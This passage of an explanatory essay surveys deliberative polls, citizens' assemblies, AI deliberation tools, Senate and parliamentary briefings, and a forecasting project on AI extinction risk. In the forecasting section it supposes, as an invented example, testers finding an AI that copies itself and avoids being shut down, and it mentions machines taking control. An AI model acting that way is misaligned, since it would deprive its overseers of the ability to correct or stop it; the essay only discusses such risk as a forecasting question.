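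They compare the AI race to a stag hunt, a situation from game theory. A party of hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post, but any hunter can leave and catch a hare alone. Suppose a share of the stag is worth 4, a hare is worth 3, and a hunter who waits for a stag that escapes gets nothing. Staying is worth 4 × *p* on average, where *p* is the chance that all the others stay, so a hunter should stay only if *p* is above 75%. Hunters who doubt that the others will stay will therefore leave to catch a hare, even though they would all prefer a share of the stag.

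AI companies and governments might all prefer to slow down together but keep racing because they expect their rivals to. Landemore and Tang think these rivals need a way to check on one another and a witness that every side trusts. Outside evaluators can do some of the checking, but a rival government has little reason to trust evaluators hired by the companies. A citizens' assembly would be more independent. However, its members could not inspect a data centre themselves, and they would have to discuss AI while many people were frightened and angry about it.

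### What each part of a deliberative poll is for

A mini-public is a small group of citizens, chosen by lot to resemble the population, who learn about and discuss an issue. A citizens' jury has up to about two dozen members. A citizens' assembly is larger (British Columbia's had about 160) and usually meets over several weekends to agree on recommendations. In a deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s, organisers survey participants before and after the discussion to see how their opinions change, but do not ask them to agree.

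The best-known example is America in One Room, which brought 526 registered voters to Dallas in September 2019 to discuss immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) explains how its parts were supposed to work.

Organisers choose participants by lot because people who volunteer for a debate tend to feel strongly about it already, as the volunteers at "GM Nation?" did. A random draw brings in people who are not campaigning on the issue, but it works less well when most of those invited do not take part. Norwegian researchers drew 24,001 names for a forum on AI in 2022 and recruited 207 people, fewer than one in a hundred. The study's supplement, *Knowledge and Support for Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector* (2024), shows that 61% of participants had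 a higher education, compared with 36% of those who did not take part. Reweighting the results by age, sex and county made almost no difference, but the weights did not correct for education or for an unusual willingness to spend a day discussing AI.

Participants receive a briefing with arguments for and against each proposal. People who follow different news sources often argue from different facts, and a shared briefing gives them a common starting point. For the Dallas forum, experts with opposing views and a nonpartisan committee checked the materials. But balance depends on which sides the organisers recognise. A briefing that split its space equally between people who fear extinction and people who want faster progress would leave out critics who think AI's present harms matter most.

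Small groups address a different source of hostility: many people rarely talk to anyone on the other side. The psychologist Gordon Allport argued in 1954 that contact between groups reduces prejudice when the groups have equal status, share a goal, cooperate, and have institutional support. In Dallas, groups of about 13 stayed together all weekend, with moderators trained to hide their own opinions. More than 90% of participants strongly disagreed that their moderator had sometimes tried to influence the group. Groups can still fail if some members stay silent. In a 2021 forum for American students, an average of 28% of each group said nothing about a given topic.

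Each group also agrees on questions for a panel of experts who disagree with one another. Writing a question together gives opponents something to do besides trying to win the argument, and the experts challenge one another's answers. But in Norway each group chose its two questions by majority vote, so a worry that only a few members shared might never have reached the panel.

At the end, participants fill in the same questionnaire again in private, rather than by a show of hands, so nobody has to defend an earlier position in public or follow the crowd. A control group answers both surveys without receiving the briefing or joining the discussion. In *Beyond Polarization*, Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) examined two large online forums and found that the control groups' answers also became more alike the second time. On a typical question, the variance (how spread out the answers are)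 fell by about 6 or 7%. Without a control group, organisers could easily have credited the discussion with that change.

If the control group receives nothing, researchers cannot tell which part of the event changed participants' minds. Fishkin and colleagues cite two earlier experiments that separated the parts. In those experiments, people who received only the information hardly changed their opinions.

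### What forums on AI have found

| Forum | Date | People who deliberated | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norwegian deliberative poll | June and September 2022 | 118 | AI in three public services |
| Meta Community Forum | 2023 | 1,545 in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States | How chatbots should behave |
| Belgian citizens' panel | February–April 2024 | 60 | AI in the European Union |
| National Deliberation on AI Policies | October 2025 | 202 across the United States and 52 in Colorado | A Colorado law on automated decisions |
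| Industry-Wide Forum | November 2025 | 503 in the United States and India | AI agents |

The clearest results come from a Norwegian study, *Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector* (Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues, 2024). Participants rated their support for officials using AI to decide where refugees settle, who gets parole, and which people on sick leave to invite to a meeting about returning to work. The scale ran from 1 (oppose very strongly) to 7 (support very strongly), and the control group had 89 people.

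| Use of AI | Deliberators, before | Deliberators, after | Control, before | Control, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settling refugees | 4.3 | 5.2 | 4.2 | 4.3 |
| Parole | 3.6 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| Sick-leave meetings | 4.3 | 5.2 | 4.0 | 4.1 |

Support for each use rose by almost a point, and on parole the average moved from mild opposition to mild support. Participants also reported knowing more about AI afterwards, and Arnesen and colleagues link this knowledge to their greater support. The link is plausible, but everyone who learned more had also read the same briefing and listened to the same experts, so a favourable slant in either could also have raised support. Both events took place before ChatGPT's release, when few people had used a chatbot that could hold a conversation.

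Participants in the Meta Community Forum also saw AI's impact more positively afterwards, especially if they had known little about AI, according to Stanford's CDDRL, which houses Fishkin's Deliberative Democracy Lab. The views of AI users and non-users became more alike. Participants met by video in 166 small groups and discussed questions such as whether chatbots should seem human and whether users should be able to have romantic relationships with them. Earlier research had also found that deliberative polling can increase optimism about AI, as Arnesen, Tai and Serban note in *Deliberation and AI Optimism*.

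For the 2025 Industry-Wide Forum, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab worked with Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. The lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants favoured using AI agents (systems that plan and act on a user's behalf) for low-risk tasks. They were wary of agents in medicine and finance but more open to them with safeguards, such as requiring the user's approval before an agent completes an action. A separate forum with Meta asked 300 Americans and 250 Indians about privacy and wearable AI devices, according to the lab's *AI Wearables*.

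The October 2025 deliberation was closer to ordinary lawmaking. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, participants discussed proposals from Colorado's AI act, which covered algorithms that help make decisions in areas such as employment, health care and housing, but did not focus on generative AI such as chatbots. The control groups had 273 people nationally and 67 in Colorado.

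The Colorado sample was too small to detect anything but a large effect. If half of its 52 participants supported a proposal, the margin of error would be about 14 percentage points, and for the control group of 67 it would be about 12. The margin for the difference between the groups after the event would be about 18 points, compared with about 9 nationally. Tracking how much each person changed can give a more precise estimate, but 52 people is still a small sample. Colorado repealed the act soon afterwards. According to the law firm Davis Polk, a narrower replacement is due to take effect in January 2027, without the duty of reasonable care or the mandatory risk-management programmes.

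Belgium held a citizens' assembly on AI in early 2024, during its presidency of the Council of the European Union. Sixty people chosen by lot met over three weekends and wrote a joint report on the role they wanted AI to have in Europe. A joint report shows what members were willing to endorse, but not how many changed their minds.

In 2019, 36 people on two citizens' juries in Coventry and Manchester spent five days considering the narrower question of how much accuracy they would give up to have an AI system explain its decisions. They preferred accuracy in medical cases, such as diagnosing a stroke, but gave explanations at least equal weight in hiring and criminal justice. A general question about trust in AI would not have shown this difference.

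None of these forums focused on extinction risk, and the results described here are about support and policy preferences, not fear or anger. They don't show that discussing extinction would also reassure people. At the Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the audience heard both sides and became slightly more worried on average. A good discussion of extinction might leave people more afraid of AI but less hostile to those who disagree with them.

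### Opponents in Dallas and allies in Colorado

America in One Room is the strongest evidence here that a forum can reduce hostility. Participants rated their feelings about each party from 0 (coldest) to 100 (warmest).

| Rating | Deliberators, before | Deliberators, after | Control, before | Control, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats' view of Republicans | 19.5 | 32.6 | 21.8 | 21.1 |
| Republicans' view of Democrats | 20.2 | 34.6 | 19.5 | 19.1 |

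This is a large fall in affective polarization, or dislike of the other side. But a rating in the low thirties is still cold, and both groups rated their own party about twice as highly as the other.

People with the most extreme opinions warmed the most toward the other party. Ten Republicans had taken the most extreme possible position on at least 16 of the 26 proposals that most divided the parties, and their average rating of Democrats rose from 5 to 29. Ten people is a very small sample, and a rating of 5 has almost no room to fall, but the result counts against the idea that only moderates benefit from such events.

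The parties also moved closer on 22 of those 26 proposals, and on 20 of them the change was statistically significant compared with the control group. The parties had been less divided on the other 21 proposals, and they moved significantly closer on only five of these.

In 2005 David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie got nearly the opposite result in Colorado. They had 63 people discuss climate change, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples in ten small groups, half of them in liberal Boulder and half in conservative Colorado Springs. The Boulder groups generally became more liberal and the Colorado Springs groups more conservative, which widened the gap between the two cities. These shifts appeared even in the anonymous answers that members gave afterwards. Members of each group also became more alike in their views.

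Group polarization is the tendency of like-minded people to become more extreme after talking together. One cause is that they hear mostly arguments for the view they already hold. Suppose six people all want to halt AI development. Each knows a different argument for a halt, and all of them know the same one against it. After they talk, everyone knows six arguments for a halt and still only one against. Each of them has a reason to become more confident, even though nobody has behaved foolishly. Another cause is that people compare themselves with the rest of the group and move towards the position that others seem to admire.

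The Dallas forum was designed to prevent both. It put opponents in the same groups, gave them arguments from each side and kept their final answers private. The Colorado groups were like-minded and tried to reach a shared verdict. The two events differed in too many ways to show which safeguard mattered most, but together they make it unlikely that discussion always affects opinion in the same way. Goyal and colleagues cite a review by Caluwaerts and colleagues of 80 papers, roughly half of which reported more polarization after deliberation and half less. A meeting of like-minded people, whether campaigners who fear extinction or engineers who think that fear absurd, resembles the Colorado groups more than the Dallas forum.

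Many of the changes in Dallas also faded. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) combined answers on the 26 divisive proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). The average for immigration fell from 4.34 to 3.17 over the weekend, but was back up to 4.01 ten months later. Across all subjects, the remaining change was so small that it seemed to disappear when compared with the control group. A year later, participants did vote differently from the control group, which Fishkin and colleagues attribute to greater interest in politics. Their warmth towards the other party may have faded too, because they went home to a bitter election campaign.

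### Who agrees with whom

A forum can change many people's minds without changing the overall amount of disagreement. If ten supporters of a pause in AI development become opponents while ten opponents become supporters, the totals stay the same. Goyal and colleagues looked for this kind of reshuffling with a statistic called Kendall's τ (tau). It compares every possible pair of participants:

*τ = (C − D)/(C + D)*

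where *C* is the number of pairs whose order stays the same and *D* is the number whose order reverses. Suppose Anna, Ben and Carla rate a proposal 2, 5 and 8. If each moves one point towards the middle, or each goes up by one, their order is unchanged and τ is 1. If only Ben moves, from 5 to 9, he is now above Carla. Two pairs have kept their order and one has reversed, so τ is 1/3.

In the 2023 Meta forum on chatbots, the typical τ was 0.327 for people who deliberated and 0.385 for the control group. τ was lower among the deliberators on 41 of 44 questions. An earlier Meta forum on behaviour in virtual worlds, with 6,342 participants from 32 countries, had a similar result on 69 of 71 questions.

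These figures can be converted into the share of pairs that keep their order, which is (1 + τ)/2. That share is about 66% for the people who discussed chatbots and 69% for those who did not, so discussion reversed about three more pairs in every hundred. The effect is consistent, but it is small and well below the 31% of pairs that reversed without discussion. This is what one would expect from Philip Converse's work, since many people may never have held a firm opinion about chatbots.

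Goyal and colleagues read the extra reshuffling as a sign that participants had reconsidered. It could also mean that a long discussion made some of them answer less consistently. A third survey a few weeks later would help distinguish the two, because a real change of mind should last longer than a careless answer.

Disagreement grew on some questions and shrank on others. In the forum on virtual worlds, answers became more spread out on 28 questions and less spread out on 43. In the forum on chatbots, they became more spread out on four questions and less spread out on 40. An organiser who promises consensus will sometimes be wrong, and on some subjects people may find through discussion that they disagree more than they thought.

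Reshuffling may still be good for the AI debate. Someone who wants a halt to AI development could leave a forum agreeing with an "accelerationist" about independent safety tests and disagreeing with another campaigner about data centres. They would then find it harder to infer a person's views from either label.

### Objections to calm as a goal

A forum can learn something useful from people's fear and anger. A tenant wrongly rejected by screening software knows something about that software that a calm expert may not. Critics of calm discussion worry that such people will seem unreasonable beside someone who cites statistics.

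In practice, successful forums have allowed for emotion. Stanford News (2021) reports that attitudes in Dallas shifted as participants learned how a policy would affect others personally, and Larry Diamond, one of the organisers, credited empathy. Results from the 2021 student forum also suggest that emotion matters. Goyal and colleagues used a language model to rate 6,232 statements from the forum's 116 groups. Groups tended to move towards the side that got more support in the discussion, and this tendency was stronger when speakers gave examples or anecdotes. Even members who had not spoken on the topic moved. Goyal and colleagues describe this as the influence of well-justified arguments, but an emotional story would also score well on their measure.

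A story can mislead people about how common a problem is, which is one reason to let them question experts afterwards. A forum that made participants less afraid of a real danger would harm them. The best answer to this objection is for forums to try to reduce contempt between people without trying to reduce their fear of AI.

Calm may also suit people who benefit from the status quo. Some results from Dallas support this suspicion. Among Democrats, support for a government savings bond for every newborn fell from 62% to 21%, and support for a $15 minimum wage fell from 82% to 59%. But Republicans' support for rejoining a Pacific trade agreement rose from 23% to 62%, and on average they moved from opposing to supporting more visas for low-skilled workers. Deliberation seems to have made people cautious about expensive proposals without turning them against change in general.

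The suspicion is harder to dismiss with AI, because companies keep building it while citizens talk. The forums in Norway and with Meta both made people more favourable to AI, which helps anyone who wants to sell it. Organisers could reduce this advantage by tying a forum to a decision with a fixed date, or by pausing the disputed activity in the meantime. Cambridge did the latter with its moratorium in 1976, but no city could pause the whole AI industry.

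The organisers' control over the briefing and the questions is a more serious problem. For the Industry-Wide Forum, academics and non-profit groups, including the Center for Democracy and Technology, checked the materials for balance and accuracy. Such checks can catch false or one-sided statements, but they do less to correct a narrow agenda. Someone who thinks companies should not build AI agents at all has little to contribute to a discussion of when an agent should ask for approval.

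One way to limit the influence of whoever writes the briefing is to let critics of the industry write part of it and let participants add proposals. Researchers could also give a random half of the groups a briefing by different authors. If opinions moved the same way in both halves, the choice of authors probably had little influence. If they did not, nobody should present the result as the informed view of the public.

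Finally, very few people take part. The 523 who completed the Dallas weekend came from an electorate of more than 150 million registered voters, so their warmer feelings could not have calmed the country. Fishkin and colleagues reply in their follow-up that a forum can still advise governments because it shows what people think when they have just considered an issue properly, and that this advice is useful even if the participants later change their minds. This is a good defence of forums as a source of advice, but not as a way to calm public debate.

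A forum's advice also has to persuade people who did not take part. *Deliberative Mini-Publics as Political Decision Mechanism* describes a survey experiment in which Norwegian voters and politicians considered imaginary forums of 14 or 218 citizens. Most thought the forum's conclusion should have a moderate influence on the decision, and they gave more weight to a referendum. Lukensmeyer (2026) concludes from three cases in the United States, in *Democracy in Practice*, that people are willing to take part in well-designed forums and accept the outcomes, but identifies representativeness and accountability as difficulties.

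### AI tools that let more people take part

Software has already made forums cheaper to hold. Stanford's online platform, which was used for the Meta forums, has an automated moderator that keeps a queue of speakers and gives each one up to 45 seconds. Groups vote on when to move to the next topic. Organisers no longer have to pay for hotels or train a moderator for every group.

Other tools try to find common ground. In 2024 researchers at Google DeepMind published the Habermas Machine, named after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher of public debate. It works in several steps:

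1. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age.
2. A language model drafts statements that might represent the whole group, and another model predicts how each member would rank them.
3. Members rank the most promising drafts and write criticisms of the winner.
4. The system revises the statement in response, and members choose again.

Across the experiments, which involved 5,734 people in Britain, participants preferred the machine's statement to a human mediator's 56% of the time. Agreement within groups rose by about 8 percentage points on average. A virtual citizens' assembly with a representative British sample produced similar results.

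A 56% preference is a modest lead, and the human mediators were other participants, not professionals. The tool is impressive mainly because it can serve thousands of groups at once. But its users write to a machine rather than talk to each other, so they miss the personal contact that Fishkin and colleagues consider important. People may also agree on a statement because it is vague. Almost everyone could accept "companies should develop AI safely", including people who disagree about whether that requires a pause.

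Summaries of large consultations can hide disagreement in a similar way. *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* (Weinberg, 2026) gives the example of 10,000 comments on a transport plan, 200 of which raise its effects on one immigrant neighbourhood. An automated summary might put those 200 under "community impact" or drop them. Weinberg recommends showing participants how the system classified their comments and letting them report mistakes.

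The same tools can still be useful. Weinberg reports that AI helped the city of Fort Collins, Colorado, to analyse more than 4,000 long responses about a disputed piece of land. California opened an online programme, Engaged California, to every resident in May 2026. According to *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026), participants most strongly supported holding AI companies accountable for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for the safe use of AI. But the participants were volunteers, so their views, like those in the feedback forms from "GM Nation?", may not be representative of the population, and using software to process more comments does not correct this.

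A chatbot could also replace the group. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) tested whether conversations with AI change opinions the same way deliberative polls do. They recruited 4,088 Americans and randomly assigned three-quarters of them to discuss a policy topic with one of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. The rest talked to a model about travel. The study used 65 policy proposals from four earlier deliberative polls, including America in One Room and the Meta forum.

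The policy conversations lasted ten minutes on average, and 44% of people said afterwards that the chatbot had changed their views. Proposals that had gained support in the deliberative polls also tended to gain support in these conversations. Hewitt and colleagues found no such pattern among people who had talked to a chatbot about travel, so chatbot use alone does not explain the pattern.

However, the chatbots did not bring the parties together. In the original polls, the average gap between Democrats and Republicans had narrowed by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10. After the chatbot conversations, it was 0.03 points wider, a difference that could easily be chance. Opinions overall also spread out slightly, though not clearly more than in the control group.

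The comparison suggests that people can pick up arguments from a chatbot but may need to meet their opponents before moving closer to their views. A weekend in Dallas differs from ten minutes at a keyboard in many other ways, though, so the comparison doesn't prove this. A fairer test would give everyone the same amount of time and randomly assign them to a chatbot, a like-minded group or a mixed group. DeliberationBench also inherits any bias in the polls it uses as a standard. If the briefing for a deliberative poll favoured one side, a chatbot that favoured the same side would appear to be a good influence.

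AI moderators may also change who takes part. People are less willing to join a discussion when AI runs it, and those who see AI as risky are the most reluctant. An AI-run forum on extinction risk could therefore lose many of the frightened people whose views its organisers most need. Offering human moderators to a random half of those invited would show how many people stay away because of the AI.

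## Expert briefings and structured disagreement

Private briefings can win politicians' attention, and structured debate can show experts why they disagree, but there is little evidence that either brings people closer to agreement on extinction risk. These formats differ in who picks the experts and how much outsiders can see.

| Design | Who picks the experts | Who takes part | What becomes public | Known effect |
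|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate AI Insight Forums, 2023 | Four senators | Over 150 experts in nine sessions, with senators and staff | Names, written statements and a policy roadmap | No broad AI law in that Congress |
| Senator Bernie Sanders' briefing, 2026 | Sanders | Three experts and any senators who come | The speakers' names | Bipartisan talks stalled within two weeks |
| ControlAI's briefings, since 2024 | The campaign itself | Usually two campaigners and one politician | Names of politicians who sign a statement | 125 signatures by May 2026 |
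| International AI Safety Report, since 2024 | The chair's team, with advisers whom governments nominate | About 100 experts | The whole report | Not measured |
| Forecasting Research Institute project, 2024 | The institute | 22 forecasters | Forecasts and reasons | Very small changes in forecasts |

### The Senate's closed forums

In 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate's Democratic leader, decided that ordinary public hearings, where senators question witnesses, would not work for AI. He wanted experts to talk to one another while senators and their staff "just listen", according to VentureBeat's *Senate begins private AI meetings*. He and three colleagues, two of them Republicans, hosted nine closed forums between September and December.

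The hosts, who called themselves the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, invited people from companies, universities, unions and civil rights groups. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sam Altman came to the first forum. Other senators could attend but not speak or ask questions that day, as Axios' *Tech CEOs descend on Washington for AI forum* (2023) reported. Few other senators came to the later sessions. Miller's *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker* (2023) lists only two besides the hosts at the eighth forum, which covered "doomsday scenarios", and five at the ninth, on national security. The mix of experts also varied. Of the 21 people at the ninth forum, two came from civil society groups and one from a union.

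Schumer opened the eighth forum by giving each of the 17 participants thirty seconds to state their "p(doom)" and "p(hope)", their probabilities that human-level AI would turn out disastrously or well. Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a figure in the double digits but saw little use in an exact number. The computer scientist Stuart Russell rejected the question because the outcome depends on what people decide to do. A forecaster can account for the chance that people decide well, but Russell had a point, since a single number doesn't show how much depends on those decisions.

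Russell also told Miller that several participants put their p(doom) at zero, and that these were almost exactly the people with a financial interest in AI. Outsiders cannot check this because the discussion was private, though Senator Chuck Schumer's office linked to participants' prepared remarks in *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*. Even if Russell was right, people who think AI is safe may be more likely to invest in it, so the pattern would not prove that money had shaped their views.

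The forums seem to have been polite. One participant called the eighth forum "constructive", and the Republican host Todd Young said he had expected more disagreement. When the last forums ended, his colleague Mike Rounds told reporters that the group was considering "five or six" bills, but he would not name them, according to Axios' *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year* (2023).

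Disagreement became open in May 2024, when the hosts published their roadmap. It recommended at least $32 billion a year for non-military AI innovation. It also asked Senate committees to define human-level AI and work out how likely and how dangerous it was. Schumer had asked the 17 participants roughly the same questions.

*US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024) collected reactions to the roadmap. IBM's chief executive praised it, but most civil society groups attacked it. The critics included Alondra Nelson and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who had both taken part in the forums. Nelson objected to a year of work behind closed doors. The directors of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, called the forums a "stalling tactic".

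That accusation assumes that Congress would otherwise have acted, which is doubtful, since it had also failed for years to pass a general privacy law. But the forums seem to have postponed the dispute more than they reduced it. Critics could not see how the hosts had weighed the arguments, so they judged the process by its result.

A closed forum may get franker answers from senior staff at AI companies, but it preserves the gap Jacob Coxon complained of between what they say in private and what they say in public. Publishing a transcript after a few months would be a reasonable compromise.

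### One hour with three experts

Sanders' briefing on 16 September 2026 was a quicker response to alarm. *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm* (Curi, 2026) reports that Sanders cited Coxon's post in his letter inviting other senators and promised them an hour with "some of the leading experts in the world". Two of the speakers, Geoffrey Hinton and Max Tegmark, had warned of extinction for years. The third, Ajeya Cotra, had helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face and could describe a real incident to the senators.

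*Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) reports that nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta was due to speak at the briefing. Sanders had already proposed a pause in AI development, and in April he had held a panel at which all four speakers agreed that warnings such as Hinton's were not overstated (Broadband Breakfast, *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists*). Speakers who agree can explain a position clearly, but they are unlikely to expose its weak points. The companies have many other chances to reach senators, so their absence matters less than the absence of an independent expert who thinks extinction is very unlikely.

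Three days later, Tegmark told Fox that concern about AI was finally breaking through in Washington (Cirrone, 2026, *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon*). Yet by 29 September, bipartisan Senate talks on AI safety had stalled, and it was unclear whether senators could introduce a joint bill before the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Some senators may have left the briefing more worried, but two weeks later there was still no agreed bill.

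### ControlAI's campaign in Britain

ControlAI, a non-profit that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, briefs politicians mostly one at a time. *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, by Leticia García Martínez, describes 140 first meetings between September 2024 and February 2026. The politician attended 126 of them, and only staff attended the rest. About 42% of the meetings were with MPs, 35% with members of the House of Lords and 22% with members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

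ControlAI's *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* estimates that 80–85% of these politicians were only somewhat familiar with AI, mainly from using chatbots for tasks such as drafting a speech. After one politician interrupted to ask what a single lawmaker could do, García Martínez began bringing up practical steps earlier, in line with Kim Witte's model of fear appeals.

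ControlAI asks the people it briefs to sign a public statement. The statement refers to the 2023 warning about extinction, describes superintelligence as a threat to national and global security, and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. Parliamentary staff who saw it early predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction".

In *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, lgonza reports that 125 politicians had signed by 5 May 2026. About 48.5% of politicians who were not already supporters signed after a meeting. The assessment ranks the campaign among the fastest of nine in Britain, but the assessment's authors belong to a group that works with ControlAI and declare a conflict of interest.

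The 48.5% does not measure how many politicians the briefings persuaded, because those who agree to a meeting are probably more sympathetic than those who ignore the invitation. Some politicians also signed without a meeting. If the rate applies to about 160 meetings, roughly 78 of the 125 signed after being briefed and the other 47 signed some other way. The statement's first sentence only reports what scientists and executives have said, so a politician could sign because they favour regulation, without a firm view about extinction.

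García Martínez reports that politicians' signatures became easier to get after the first 40 or 50, because supporters introduced their colleagues and others felt safer joining people they trusted. As in an availability cascade, the later signatures are weaker evidence that each signer had judged the danger independently.

ControlAI then drafted a bill to ban superintelligence, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. Bills of this kind very rarely become law. Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister in September 2026 to support Sobel's bill, but the government replied that a ban was not the right approach.

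Robbins (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse is Extremely Boring Now*, objects that rich American lobbyists, not constituents, are driving this campaign. AI had not featured in Ipsos's unprompted survey of what worries British people. "Lobbying" is accurate, and lgonza uses the word too. But the survey result doesn't mean that voters oppose the campaign, and politicians sometimes must deal with dangers before most people think about them.

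ControlAI's supporters can also reply that the industry lobbies far more. The assessment counts at least 530 AI-related meetings between ministers and the industry or its allies from late 2024 to the end of 2025, compared with about one for ControlAI. These figures leave out meetings with ordinary MPs, whom ControlAI mainly targets. Ministers seem to hear mostly from companies while some backbenchers hear from campaigners, so the two lobbies probably don't balance each other. A joint briefing would make it easier for each politician to compare the arguments.

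### Whether briefings change what politicians do

Experiments in other policy areas show that information can change what politicians do, at least when the proposal is cheap and uncontroversial. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira, Rao and Santini, 2021) reports an experiment in which randomly chosen Brazilian mayors learned about research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. Learning this made their municipalities 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters.

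In *The Role of Evidence in Politics*, Baekgaard and colleagues (2019) showed 954 Danish local politicians figures comparing two service providers. When the researchers labelled one provider public and the other private, a politically divisive distinction, the politicians often misread the figures in favour of the kind they already preferred. Giving them more evidence made them rely more on their existing attitudes.

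Lobbying may also influence legislators less than campaigners hope. Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer worked with advocacy groups on four field experiments in two American state legislatures and found no clear effect on legislators' positions.

AI regulation in Britain may still be closer to the Brazilian case than to the Danish one. García Martínez expected large differences between the parties and found few. If parties take opposing positions on superintelligence, later briefings will probably persuade fewer people. ControlAI could measure its effect by randomly choosing which willing politicians to meet first, then comparing their votes and public statements with those of the willing politicians it has not yet met.

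### The International AI Safety Report

Governments at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit agreed to support a shared scientific assessment of advanced AI, which Yoshua Bengio chairs. About 30 countries, along with the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD, nominated members of an advisory panel for the first full edition, which came out in January 2025. Bengio's team recruited the writers, who had the final say over the content. Companies and civil society groups commented on drafts. Governments can therefore influence who gives advice, but unlike with the summaries of United Nations climate reports, they do not negotiate the text line by line.

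The International AI Safety Report deals with disagreement mainly by describing it. The 2025 edition says that some experts think humans losing control of AI is implausible, some think it likely, and others think it fairly unlikely but serious enough to need attention. It gives no combined probability. This is fairer than pretending that experts agree, but it doesn't show how many hold each view or which evidence would settle the matter. The report also describes an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may choose poor rules, while those that wait for proof may act too late.

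The second edition, published in February 2026, concentrated on "emerging risks" from the most capable systems and dropped the separate chapters on bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. That made room for more detail on misuse and loss of control, but it gave people who put present harms first less reason to see the report as theirs too. Bengio's team had also begun to publish shorter updates between editions, because a yearly report dates quickly.

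Nobody appears to have tested whether reading the report changes officials' beliefs. Governments that supported it have not always agreed politically. The United States and Britain both backed the report, but less than two weeks after its first full edition came out, they declined to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit. The United States then declined to back the 2026 edition. A shared description of the evidence can settle some factual disputes, but governments that accept it may still want different things.

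### Eight weeks of structured disagreement

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out why informed people disagree so much about the risk of human extinction from AI. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents investigate their dispute together. The researchers recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. Most of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with unusually good records in earlier forecasting contests. Most of the worried group were specialists recommended by contacts in the effective altruism movement.

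For eight weeks the participants read each other's arguments, discussed them and revised their forecasts. The main question was how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity would never recover.

| Group | Median forecast at the start | Median forecast at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Worried | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% |

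The gap narrowed by about five percentage points, almost entirely because the worried group lowered its estimates. At the end, that group's median estimate was still more than 160 times the sceptics'.

The institute found little sign that the groups had misunderstood each other or failed to engage. It also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change people's forecasts. A forecast can be split according to how such a question turns out:

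*p = c × a + (1 − c) × b*

where *p* is the overall chance of catastrophe, *c* is the chance that the answer is yes, *a* is the forecast if it is yes and *b* is the forecast if it is no.

Suppose two people who forecast the risk from AI are asked whether testers will find, before 2030, an AI that can copy itself and avoid being shut down. The worried forecaster gives this a 50% chance. Their risk forecast is 20%, and it would rise to 25% if testers found such an AI and fall to 15% if they did not. The sceptic gives it a 10% chance, and their risk forecast of 0.12% would rise to 0.3% or fall to 0.1%. Finding such an AI would make both more worried but widen the gap between them from about 20 points to almost 25. If testers did not find one, the gap would still be about 15 points, so the two would probably go on disagreeing either way.

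These numbers are invented, but the project's result was similar. The best short-term crux was a question about this kind of ability, and the institute expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap. Much more of the disagreement concerned the longer term. The sceptics generally expected slower change and thought humanity would be very hard to wipe out. The worried group gave more weight to the possibility of machines more capable than people taking control.

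The groups were much closer on the broader question of whether AI would cause severe harm over the next thousand years, which included a large fall in human well-being as well as extinction. The sceptics' median estimate was 30%, compared with 40% for the worried group. Someone who heard only the figures for 2100 might think the sceptics saw no danger in AI.

Nobody can score the forecasts for 2100 yet, so nobody knows whether the discussion made them more accurate. An earlier tournament the institute ran in 2022 gives a partial test. Its superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and its experts gave 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025, so both groups had underestimated progress, the superforecasters by more. But across the tournament's short-term questions, forecasters' accuracy had no clear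 relationship to how worried they were about extinction.

The 2024 project measured forecasts rather than dislike between the two sides, so it cannot show whether participants left with more respect for their opponents. It had only 22 participants, and most of the specialists were on one side. It still improved on an ordinary panel discussion, because it showed that explaining the same arguments further would probably not settle the dispute. The institute could now ask the same 22 people how much the attack on Hugging Face has changed their forecasts.

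### What listeners make of "10%"

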